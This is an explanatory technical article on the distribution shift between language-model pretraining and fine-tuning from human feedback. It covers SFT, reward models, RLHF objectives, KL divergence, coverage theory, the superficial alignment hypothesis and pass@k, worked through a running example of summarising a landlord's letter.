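# Distribution shift between language-model pretraining and fine-tuning from human feedback

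## The training stages and what shifts between them

A large language model trains in two broad phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large and general collection of web pages, books and code. In fine-tuning, it trains on far less data, which the developer picks so that the model will answer requests well. This change is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model has trained on and the data it next trains or works on. Because of the shift, a model that predicts web text well may still be a poor starting point for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may damage abilities that the model gained in pretraining.

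The standard recipe, which comes from OpenAI, has three stages after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to score highly on that reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used this recipe to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to requests of all kinds, producing the InstructGPT models.

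This section follows one request through all the training stages. Suppose a landlord writes to tell a tenant that a contractor will replace the boiler on Tuesday, the hot water will be off from nine to five, and somebody must be home to let the engineer in. The letter also contains two paragraphs of pleasantries. The tenant pastes it into a language model and adds, "Summarise this letter in one sentence."

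### Pretraining

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text, and pretraining adjusts the model to make real text probable. In the notation of the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, slightly adapted, it minimises the cross-entropy loss

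$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $x$ is a text from the pretraining data, $x_t$ is its token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before that, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters. If the next token in the landlord's letter is "Tuesday" and the model gave it probability 0.8, that token adds $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ to the loss. At probability 0.1 it adds 2.30.

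Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. On the web, a letter followed by an instruction may well come from a school worksheet, so a likely continuation of the tenant's prompt is another instruction, such as "Now underline the verbs." A one-sentence summary is also possible, but only as likely as it is on similar pages. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion (175B) parameters, might continue a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a string of similar requests. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model follows a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy.

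### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, somebody writes the response that the model should have given. For the letter it might be: "The hot water will be off from nine to five on Tuesday, and you need to be in to let the engineer replace the boiler." Training then continues on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

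This is the pretraining loss applied to different text. The sum covers only the response because developers usually mask the prompt so that the model does not learn to write users' questions. Developers also wrap the prompt in a chat template, whose special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template is unfamiliar input to a base model, which has normally been trained with only a few such tokens, such as those marking the start and end of a text. The learning rate is also lower in SFT. According to the RLHF Book, the peak rate for the open OLMo 2 models fell from $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining to $1\times10^{-5}$ in SFT.

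SFT changes the model's behaviour quickly. In an exercise that accompanies the book, a 1B-parameter base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed turn markers. After a few hundred steps of SFT, it answers concisely and then stops.

### The reward model and RLHF

A model that imitates demonstrations can now summarise the letter, though perhaps not well. Stiennon and colleagues explained why imitation falls short. The cross-entropy loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, so writing "Wednesday" for "Tuesday" may add no more to the loss than writing "plumber" for "engineer". The loss also rewards the model for assigning probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones.

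Preferences supply the missing information. A labeller sees two summaries of the letter, "Your landlord has written about the boiler" and the fuller one above, and picks the fuller one. Developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, on many such choices:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

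Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the fuller summary is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the fuller summary scores one point higher, the chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

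In the last stage the language model writes summaries of its own and the reward model scores them. Researchers now speak of the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. An algorithm with the name PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, in small steps, to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

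or, as a loss, to minimise $-J(\theta)$. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Stiennon and colleagues gave it two jobs: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model trained.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, derives:

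$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal policy is the SFT model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose the SFT model gives the vague summary probability 0.8 and the fuller one 0.2, and the fuller one's reward is one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$ the fuller summary's probability rises to 0.65, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to more than 0.999. A summary that starts with zero probability keeps it whatever its reward. Fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on coverage, the probability that a model already gives to good responses.

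The extra stage improved summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by labellers. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3B RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7B. The content also changed. For one post about a date at the beach, the 6.7B RLHF model mentioned that the writer was nervous and had never been on a date before, while the 6.7B SFT model left out both details.

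Developers have since rearranged these steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models of 7B and 32B parameters that go through SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come largely from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The recipe for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps RLHF as a separate stage after the one with verifiable rewards. Lambert's *Training Overview* reports that several recent recipes train a set of specialist models and distil them into one at the end.

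### Three changes under one name

In statistics, distribution shift means that training data and test data follow different distributions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right output for each input stays the same, from concept shift, where the right output for a given input changes. Moving from pretraining to fine-tuning involves both, and it also changes the objective, which the statistical definition does not cover.

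The inputs change from web pages to requests. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers, and about 46% of the prompts in their reward-model dataset asked for text generation and another 11% for brainstorming. The desired output also changes. Given a letter and a request to summarise it, pretraining favours whatever would probably come next on a page, while fine-tuning favours the summary. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes both changes but keeps the pretraining objective of maximising the likelihood of given text.

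RLHF also changes the objective from likelihood to reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write every method's update as the gradient of each token's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in pretraining and SFT. In the simplest form of RLHF, it is the reward minus the penalty term, and this difference can be negative. RLHF can therefore lower the probability of a bad summary directly, whereas SFT can lower it only by raising the probability of something else.

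| | Pretraining | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | General text | Requests in a chat template | Requests in a chat template |
| Desired output | A likely continuation | The demonstrator's response | A response that labellers prefer |
| Objective | Likelihood | Likelihood | Reward, less a penalty for drift |
| Source of the text in training | The authors of the corpus | People or other models | The model itself |

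Distinguishing the three matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Putting requests and responses into the later part of pretraining, as Ettinger and colleagues did, makes the inputs and desired outputs of fine-tuning more familiar to the model, but the training objective still changes from likelihood to reward.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

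$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose only two things can happen after the tenant's request: the model summarises the letter or it carries on writing it. An old model does each with probability 0.5, and a new one summarises with probability 0.9. Then

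$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new}) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

The gap between the two values widens as the new model's probability of continuing the text falls to zero. When its probability of giving the summary is 0.99, the values are 0.64 and 1.61. At 1, the first is only 0.69 and the second is infinite, because the old model still sometimes continues the text and the new one never does.

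Training uses both directions of the KL divergence. Minimising the cross-entropy loss, in pretraining or in SFT, amounts to minimising the forward direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{data}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which penalises a model for giving little probability to anything in the data. The RLHF penalty, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the reverse direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})$. It penalises the policy for responses that the SFT model would hardly ever produce, but adds little penalty when the policy stops producing some of the SFT model's usual responses.

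### On-policy data and forgetting

The last row of the table reflects a common distinction in this literature, between on-policy and off-policy data. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from another source, such as a human demonstrator or a different model. Strictly, on-policy responses must come from the model as it is after its latest update. Preference-tuning researchers often use the term more loosely, as the RLHF Book notes, and also count responses from the checkpoint at which tuning began.

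In SFT on human demonstrations, the model learns to predict each token that follows text a person wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues listed this mismatch among the weaknesses of imitation. On-policy training removes this mismatch but creates another, because the reward model was trained on comparisons between earlier models' responses and has to score responses that look less and less like them as the policy changes.

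Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. For example, a model fine-tuned only on summaries of English letters may become worse at translating French. The SFT loss contains no term for translation, so an update that improves the summaries lowers the loss even if it makes the translations worse. Researchers call forgetting an alignment tax when it results from training a model to follow human preferences.

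### Why developers train in stages

Training goes through these shifts because there are too few examples of good responses to train on from the start. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for its reward model, with labels from about 40 contractors. Labels are also noisy. In the summarisation work, researchers agreed with one another about which summary was better only 73% of the time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that fine-tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and argued that fine-tuning on this scale mostly brings out abilities that GPT-3 already had.

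The proportions have not changed much, although the absolute numbers have. The 7B Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, while all the fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 family came to 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth as much, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that the fine-tuning data for the family's instruction-following models consists of 2,152,112 SFT examples and 259,922 preference pairs.

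Most of this newer material is synthetic. For the preference data of their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues paired responses from a 32B model with responses from a 0.6B model and treated the larger model's as better. Generating demonstrations and preferences with models is much cheaper, so they are less scarce than they were in 2022. Fine-tuning also takes more work than its token counts suggest. The 32B reasoning model took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took that long partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

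A low next-token loss doesn't fully determine how later fine-tuning will go, so a developer who trains in stages has to test whether a given base model is ready. If it isn't, one option is midtraining, a phase before fine-tuning that mixes specialised data with general text. The developer then chooses between training on demonstrations and using reinforcement learning. To limit forgetting, the developer can mix general text into SFT, add a pretraining term to the RLHF objective, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or train on text and rewards in the same run instead of in strict stages. The fine-tuning loss doesn't measure abilities outside the fine-tuning data, so the developer also has to decide how to check those separately.

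## What next-token prediction leaves undetermined

A language model can match its corpus closely and still be a poor starting point for a later task. The most likely text is often not the text that people prefer. The corpus may contain very few examples of the task. And a model trained on human-written prefixes has to continue its own text when it generates, so one mistake can lead to others.

### Likely text and preferred text

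A model that predicts text better is not necessarily more useful to the tenant. If most web pages that resemble the prompt are school worksheets, lowering the loss makes the model more likely to write another worksheet question instead of a summary.

The loss also gives every token equal weight. Suppose the ideal summary consists of the word "Tuesday" and ten tokens of ordinary phrasing. One model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.9 and each of the other tokens 0.5, for a total loss of 7.04. Another gives "Tuesday" only 0.1 and each of the others 0.65, for a total of 6.61. The second model has the lower loss, but it would write something other than "Tuesday" nine times out of ten.

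OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the 175B GPT-3, noted that the pretraining objective weights all tokens equally and does not account for which ones matter most. It added that users have to recast every task as a prediction problem, although a useful assistant might be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal. The researchers expected pure prediction to hit limits as models grew. The remedies they proposed included learning the objective from humans and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL), which together make up RLHF. OpenAI's labellers later preferred the answers of a 1.3B model tuned in this way to those of GPT-3.

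The same paper left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the examples in a prompt or only recognises tasks from its training. It suggested that the answer varies by task, since a model must have learned to translate during pretraining but may learn from the prompt how to use a made-up word. How well a model performs tasks like translation depends heavily on how often they appear in the corpus.

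### Tasks that the corpus hardly contains

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied a task in which the model receives a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product, known as the parity. They controlled how often the training examples were long, writing out the running product bit by bit, or short, giving only the answer. The long examples are easy to learn from because each step multiplies the last result by one more bit. Learning from the short ones is believed to take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the string.

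The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on strings of 50 bits. When 75% of the examples were long, the model soon solved the task. When 25% were long, its answers under greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token) were still no better than guesses after nearly 13 million examples. The threshold between success and failure was at about one third long examples.

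The one-third threshold follows from assuming that the model has learned to write running products but can only guess at short answers. Its most probable first token is the first bit, because long examples always begin with that bit and short ones begin with it half the time. When 25% of examples are long, long examples that begin with the first bit make up 0.25 of the total, and short ones make up 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Stopping after the first bit is then more probable than continuing, so the model gives a one-token answer, which is right half the time. The two shares are equal when exactly one third of the examples are long.

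The model has nevertheless learned the method. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it writes a long, correct answer 25% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it is right 62.5% of the time. Long answers make up 40% of the correct ones, so RL that trains only on correct answers raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, past the threshold. In the experiments, RL took greedy accuracy from chance to 100% after very few examples, though it could fail if it began too early in pretraining. Tsilivis and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B when they fine-tuned it on mixtures of short and long solutions to mathematics problems.

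Their explanation assumes the corpus contains some correct demonstrations. For a simplified linear model, they proved that pretraining followed by RL learns parity efficiently as long as the share of long, worked examples is not exponentially small in the number of bits. If that share is zero, sampling produces no worked solutions for RL to reward.

### Errors that compound

A base model summarizing a landlord's letter might write "Wednesday" when the letter gives another day. The most likely continuation agrees with what came before, so the model may well go on to advise the tenant to stay at home on the wrong day. The pretraining loss does not measure this second mistake, because in pretraining the model only continues human-written text, while here it is continuing its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

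Suppose a model makes an error at one token in a thousand when the text so far is sound, and every token after its first error is also wrong. The expected number of wrong tokens is 4.9 in a 100-token response and 368 in a 1,000-token response. If the model recovered immediately from each error, these numbers would be 0.1 and 1. The faster growth without recovery matches a standard result in imitation learning, the study of how machines copy an expert's behaviour, that errors grow with the square of the length in the worst case. If the learner also trains on situations its own behaviour leads to, with an expert supplying the right action in each, errors grow only in proportion to length.

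Errors usually compound less in language models than in the worst case. A driving program that copies a human may drift further off the road with every second, but a language model can often return to the subject after an odd sentence, and sometimes corrects itself. Its typical failure is repetition, where each repeat of a phrase makes the next more probable. Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias contributes to repetition and to models' tendency to invent facts. Two models with the same loss on human text may still differ in how well they recover from their own mistakes.

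### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Coverage Principle* which property of a base model makes later training succeed. They studied best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Earlier work had found that a model's performance with this method is a good predictor of its performance after RL.

Write $\pi_D$ for the distribution of responses in the data and $\pi_\theta$ for the model. The coverage profile is

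$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of the data's responses to which the model gives a probability at least N times lower than the data does. Despite the name, a low value is good. Suppose the full summary of the letter has a probability of 0.2 in the data and 0.002 under the model, a ratio of 100. At N = 50, the summary counts as uncovered and adds 0.2 to the profile for that prompt. At N = 200, it counts as covered.

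The profile governs best-of-N sampling because a model needs about N attempts to produce a response that it makes N times too rare. If a policy that performs the later task well gives a total probability of $c$ to responses that the model makes at least 2N times too rare, the model gives them at most $c/(2N)$. In N attempts, its chance of producing at least one of them is at most $N \times c/(2N) = c/2$. If only these responses earn a reward, the good policy scores $c$ and best-of-N sampling scores at most $c/2$.

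Good coverage is also enough for success. If $\text{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples bring the expected reward to within $\text{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ of the good policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about six times $M$. The guarantee holds for any reward, but the argument that good coverage is necessary relies on the worst-case reward for the model, so a model with poor coverage may still do well on a particular task.

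### Why a low loss guarantees little

Developers cannot compute the coverage profile of a base model, because they don't know the true probability of each response. They can measure the cross-entropy loss, which differs from the forward KL divergence only by a constant. Chen and colleagues connect the two quantities with a bound that holds for N greater than $e \approx 2.72$:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}{\log(N/e)}$$

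The KL divergence is the average, over the data, of the logarithm of the ratio in the coverage profile. If a share $c$ of responses have a ratio of at least $N$, they contribute at least $c\log N$ to this average. The other responses can lower the average by at most $c$, because $\log u \le u-1$. The divergence is therefore at least $c\log N - c = c\log(N/e)$.

The bound improves slowly as N grows. With a divergence of 0.5, it limits the coverage failure to 14% at N = 100 and to 6% at N = 10,000. To guarantee 5%, N has to be about 60,000.

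The bound is much weaker for long responses, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. At 0.01 per token, a response of 50 tokens has a divergence of 0.5, as in the example above. A response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10, and the bound at N = 100 is 2.8, which doesn't limit a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about $10^{87}$ samples.

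Coverage need not get worse as divergence grows. Chen and colleagues trained six-layer GPT-2-like transformers, with about 11M parameters, to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In every version, 5% of the graphs followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. The final divergence rose in proportion to path length, while the coverage failure stayed about the same.

### A rare outcome

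In the simplest case, a letter either comes with a summary or doesn't. Suppose that 1% of letters on the web come with one, that the corpus contains 50 letters, and that the model sets the probability of a summary to the frequency it observes. The chance that none of the 50 letters has a summary is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, and in that case the model sets the probability to zero.

In that case the model gives summaries a probability of zero, so the KL divergence from data to model is infinite. But the coverage failure is only 0.01 at every N, because summaries are the only uncovered outcome and make up 1% of the data. In the remaining 40% of cases, at least one summary appears, the model gives summaries a probability of at least 0.02, and the coverage failure at N = 2 is almost always zero.

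Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for next-token prediction in general. If a model gives a response 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that example is $\log N$ lower than the true distribution's. A model that does this on many examples cannot be the best fit to the data. Their bound on the coverage failure therefore shrinks as examples accumulate, with no explicit dependence on response length. The bound assumes an ideal learner that finds the best fit. When they analysed ordinary stochastic gradient descent in a simplified linear model, they found a dependence on length, which rescaling the gradients removed.

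For the tenant, however, that 0.01 is what matters. If the later task rewards only summaries, a model that gives them zero probability will fail no matter how many responses it samples. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that good responses to the task are already reasonably likely in the data. If responses in the data are correct 10% of the time, coverage failure can be ten times as high on the task as over all the data. If they are correct 1% of the time, it can be a hundred times as high, enough to turn a failure of 0.01 into complete failure on the task.

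The theory also assumes that pretraining and fine-tuning share the same prompts, but switching from web pages to a chat template violates this assumption. Relaxing it adds a term for the mismatch. Researchers also don't know the minimum coverage that RL requires, as opposed to best-of-N sampling. The profile compares whole responses, so it treats two derivations of the same answer as separate outcomes, which may make a model look worse than it is.

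Coverage can worsen while the loss falls, even on data that cover the task. In another of the graph experiments, the correct path followed one rule in 90% of graphs and the opposite rule in 10%, and the model could not tell the two groups apart. The divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then worsened.

Consider a simplified version with two candidate paths, where one is correct 90% of the time and the other 10%. A model that gives each path a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, while a model that matches the frequencies has a loss of 0.33. With one sample, the first model is right 50% of the time and the second 82%. With ten samples, the first model produces at least one right answer 99.9% of the time and the second 96.5%. The model with the higher loss is therefore better for a developer who can sample many times and check the results.

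Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing between checkpoints by a tournament. For each candidate, the developer finds the rival that most often assigns real responses at least N times the probability the candidate does. The developer then picks the candidate whose rival does this least often. The method doesn't require knowing the true probabilities, and in the graph experiment it selected better checkpoints for repeated sampling than choosing by loss did.

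### Equal loss, unequal results

Coverage depends only on the probabilities that a model outputs. Fine-tuning changes the parameters that produce them, and two models with identical outputs can differ internally. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether such differences matter. They trained models of 2M to 730M parameters on artificial text whose true probabilities they knew, so they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. Most of the models were transformers that filled in masked words instead of predicting the next one. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representations to recover hidden features of the text, such as grammatical categories.

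One experiment on an artificial language compared a normally trained 235M-parameter transformer with one that had an extra training objective, which damaged later performance without changing the pretraining loss. The comparison also included a hypothetical lookup table that represents a sentence only by the correct probabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
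|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss but performs worst on the later tasks. Larger models also scored 2 to 7 percentage points higher on these tasks than smaller models with almost the same loss, and models kept improving on them after their loss stopped falling.

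Liu and colleagues traced the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. On a third task, the adversarially trained model was less than half as flat by their measure and 5.5 points less accurate. They proved, under some regularity conditions, that gradient descent drifts towards flatter solutions even after the loss has reached its minimum. This happens because text is never fully predictable, so the gradients stay noisy and keep moving the parameters. The differences were clearest when models were close to the minimum loss, which models trained on real text do not reach.

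*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger experiment, which pretrained models on 500 billion tokens with modified versions of the usual loss. One version concentrated more probability on the correct token, and another left the predictions more spread out. The models ended with similar perplexity, a standard measure of prediction equal to the exponential of the loss per token. After midtraining and RL on mathematics, the models with more concentrated predictions did better, both at 4B parameters and in a 10B-parameter model that uses about 0.5B parameters for each token. In the graph experiment above, the less concentrated model was better for repeated sampling, but spreading probability out helps only if the probability goes to good responses.

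Researchers have also tested whether the loss predicts scores on standard benchmarks for models that have not been fine-tuned. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or at some point got worse.

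The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models pretrained on the web corpus RedPajama looked better than models pretrained on another web corpus, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Details of the test mattered too. CommonsenseQA gave a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

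There is also a good case that pretraining data and loss largely determine a model's capabilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the pretraining data determine how losses on different datasets and tasks relate to one another. Model size, optimiser settings and tokenizer had little effect, as did switching from a transformer such as Llama to a quite different architecture such as Mamba. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on this result to compare designs using models of 4M to 268M parameters. They assume that models with the same pretraining data and equal perplexity have equal capabilities, including capabilities that nobody can predict.

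These findings conflict less than they seem to. Much of the irregularity in the benchmark results appeared when researchers compared different corpora or test formats, and the case that models with equal loss are equally capable applies only when they are trained on the same corpus. Liu and colleagues found gaps on a fixed corpus, but they used artificial text and, in part, training designed to create the gaps. Wu and colleagues changed the pretraining objective. A developer who varies only a model's size or architecture can therefore use loss as a reasonable guide to its abilities before fine-tuning. Loss is a weaker guide for comparing corpora or objectives, and none of the evidence for equal capability shows that models with equal loss respond equally well to RLHF.

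### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In their 2023 paper *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, fine-tuning has little left to do, and perhaps none of this matters much.

Their main evidence was a 65B LLaMA model that they fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, according to an expert's answer printed in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on automated literature review. If 1,000 examples can turn a text predictor into a competitive assistant, the predictor must already have had most of the assistant's abilities.

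Other results support the hypothesis. Developers can adapt a model by training a set of parameters less than 1% of its size. Lin and colleagues showed in 2024 that a careful prompt can make a base model follow instructions without fine-tuning. They also gave base and tuned models the same partial responses, written by the tuned model, and compared their predictions for the next token. The predictions mostly agreed, and many of the differences were about style, such as greetings and disclaimers.

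This kind of agreement can exaggerate how similar two models are, because the base model is given the tuned model's text as its prefix at every step. Suppose the models agree on 95% of tokens and the disagreements fall at random. Generating on its own, the base model would reproduce a 50-token response only 8% of the time, and a single different token near the start could turn the rest of the response back into the worksheet.

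The most precise version of the hypothesis measures how much information a model still needs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* defines the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

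The program may contain training examples, extra parameters or a prompt, and all of these count towards its length. The hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that work. They tested tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions. For models of 3B to 32B parameters, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some of these tasks.

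In the same experiments, fine-tuning greatly shortened the programs needed to reach performance that pretraining had already made possible. With only the pretrained versions of the 3B and 7B models, reaching the best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. With the fine-tuned versions, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level. The measure leaves out the data and computation needed to find a program, which may be large even when the program is short.

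Later work found that the hypothesis holds better for style than for reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) reported that performance on reasoning tasks kept improving significantly as they added fine-tuning examples. With suitable fine-tuning, models also became much better at using knowledge not in their pretraining data. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their tests had objectively correct answers, whereas LIMA's judges chose the response they preferred. Judges may prefer a fluent, well-organised response even if its reasoning is no better.

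*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated the two effects within the same models. It isolated the part of fine-tuning that only alters how a model selects its final tokens, and added that part to base models of 7B and 13B parameters. The base models became as safe and inoffensive as their fine-tuned counterparts. They also improved on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but still scored below the fine-tuned models.

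The hypothesis is therefore most plausible where the base model already produces good responses fairly often, as it does for many matters of tone and format. Fine-tuning then mainly has to make those responses more frequent. When good responses are rare or absent, fine-tuning has to do more, and demonstrations from people or stronger models can supply good responses that the base model would not have produced. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the distinction between making existing behaviour more likely and adding new behaviour matters more than the choice between SFT and RL.

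## Testing whether a base model is ready for fine-tuning

RL can reward only the responses that a model produces, so before fine-tuning, a developer needs to know how often the base model already produces good ones.

### Reweighting a rare response

Suppose the developer skips SFT and applies RL directly to the base model, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The ideal policy is then the base model reweighted by reward. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$.

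Suppose the base model writes a good summary of the landlord's letter once in a million attempts, and every other response gets a reward 1 lower. With $\beta = 0.1$, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the good summary by about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%. With $\beta = 0.05$, its probability rises to 99.8%. If the base model gives a summary zero probability, it stays at zero for any $\beta$.

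Training may fall far short of this optimum because RL learns from samples. Even 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million summary, and until one is sampled, no reward pushes the model towards it.

### Measuring readiness with pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

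| Success rate per attempt | Pass@16 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.3% |

These numbers matter because of how RL algorithms use samples. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If all the responses in a group of 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. About one group in seven contains a success when the success rate is 1%, compared with one in 625 when it is 0.01%.

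To estimate pass@k, a developer draws $n$ responses to each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the correct ones, $c$. Putting $c/n$ into the formula above gives an estimate that is too low on average. The usual unbiased estimate is the chance that a random choice of $k$ of the $n$ responses includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct responses out of 64, this gives 44% for pass@16, while the cruder method gives 40%.

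Pass@k can distinguish between models with the same single-attempt accuracy. Suppose one model solves every problem 10% of the time, while another always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but with 16 attempts per problem, the first scores 81% and the second still scores 10%. RL gets far more training signal from the first model because it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on every problem.

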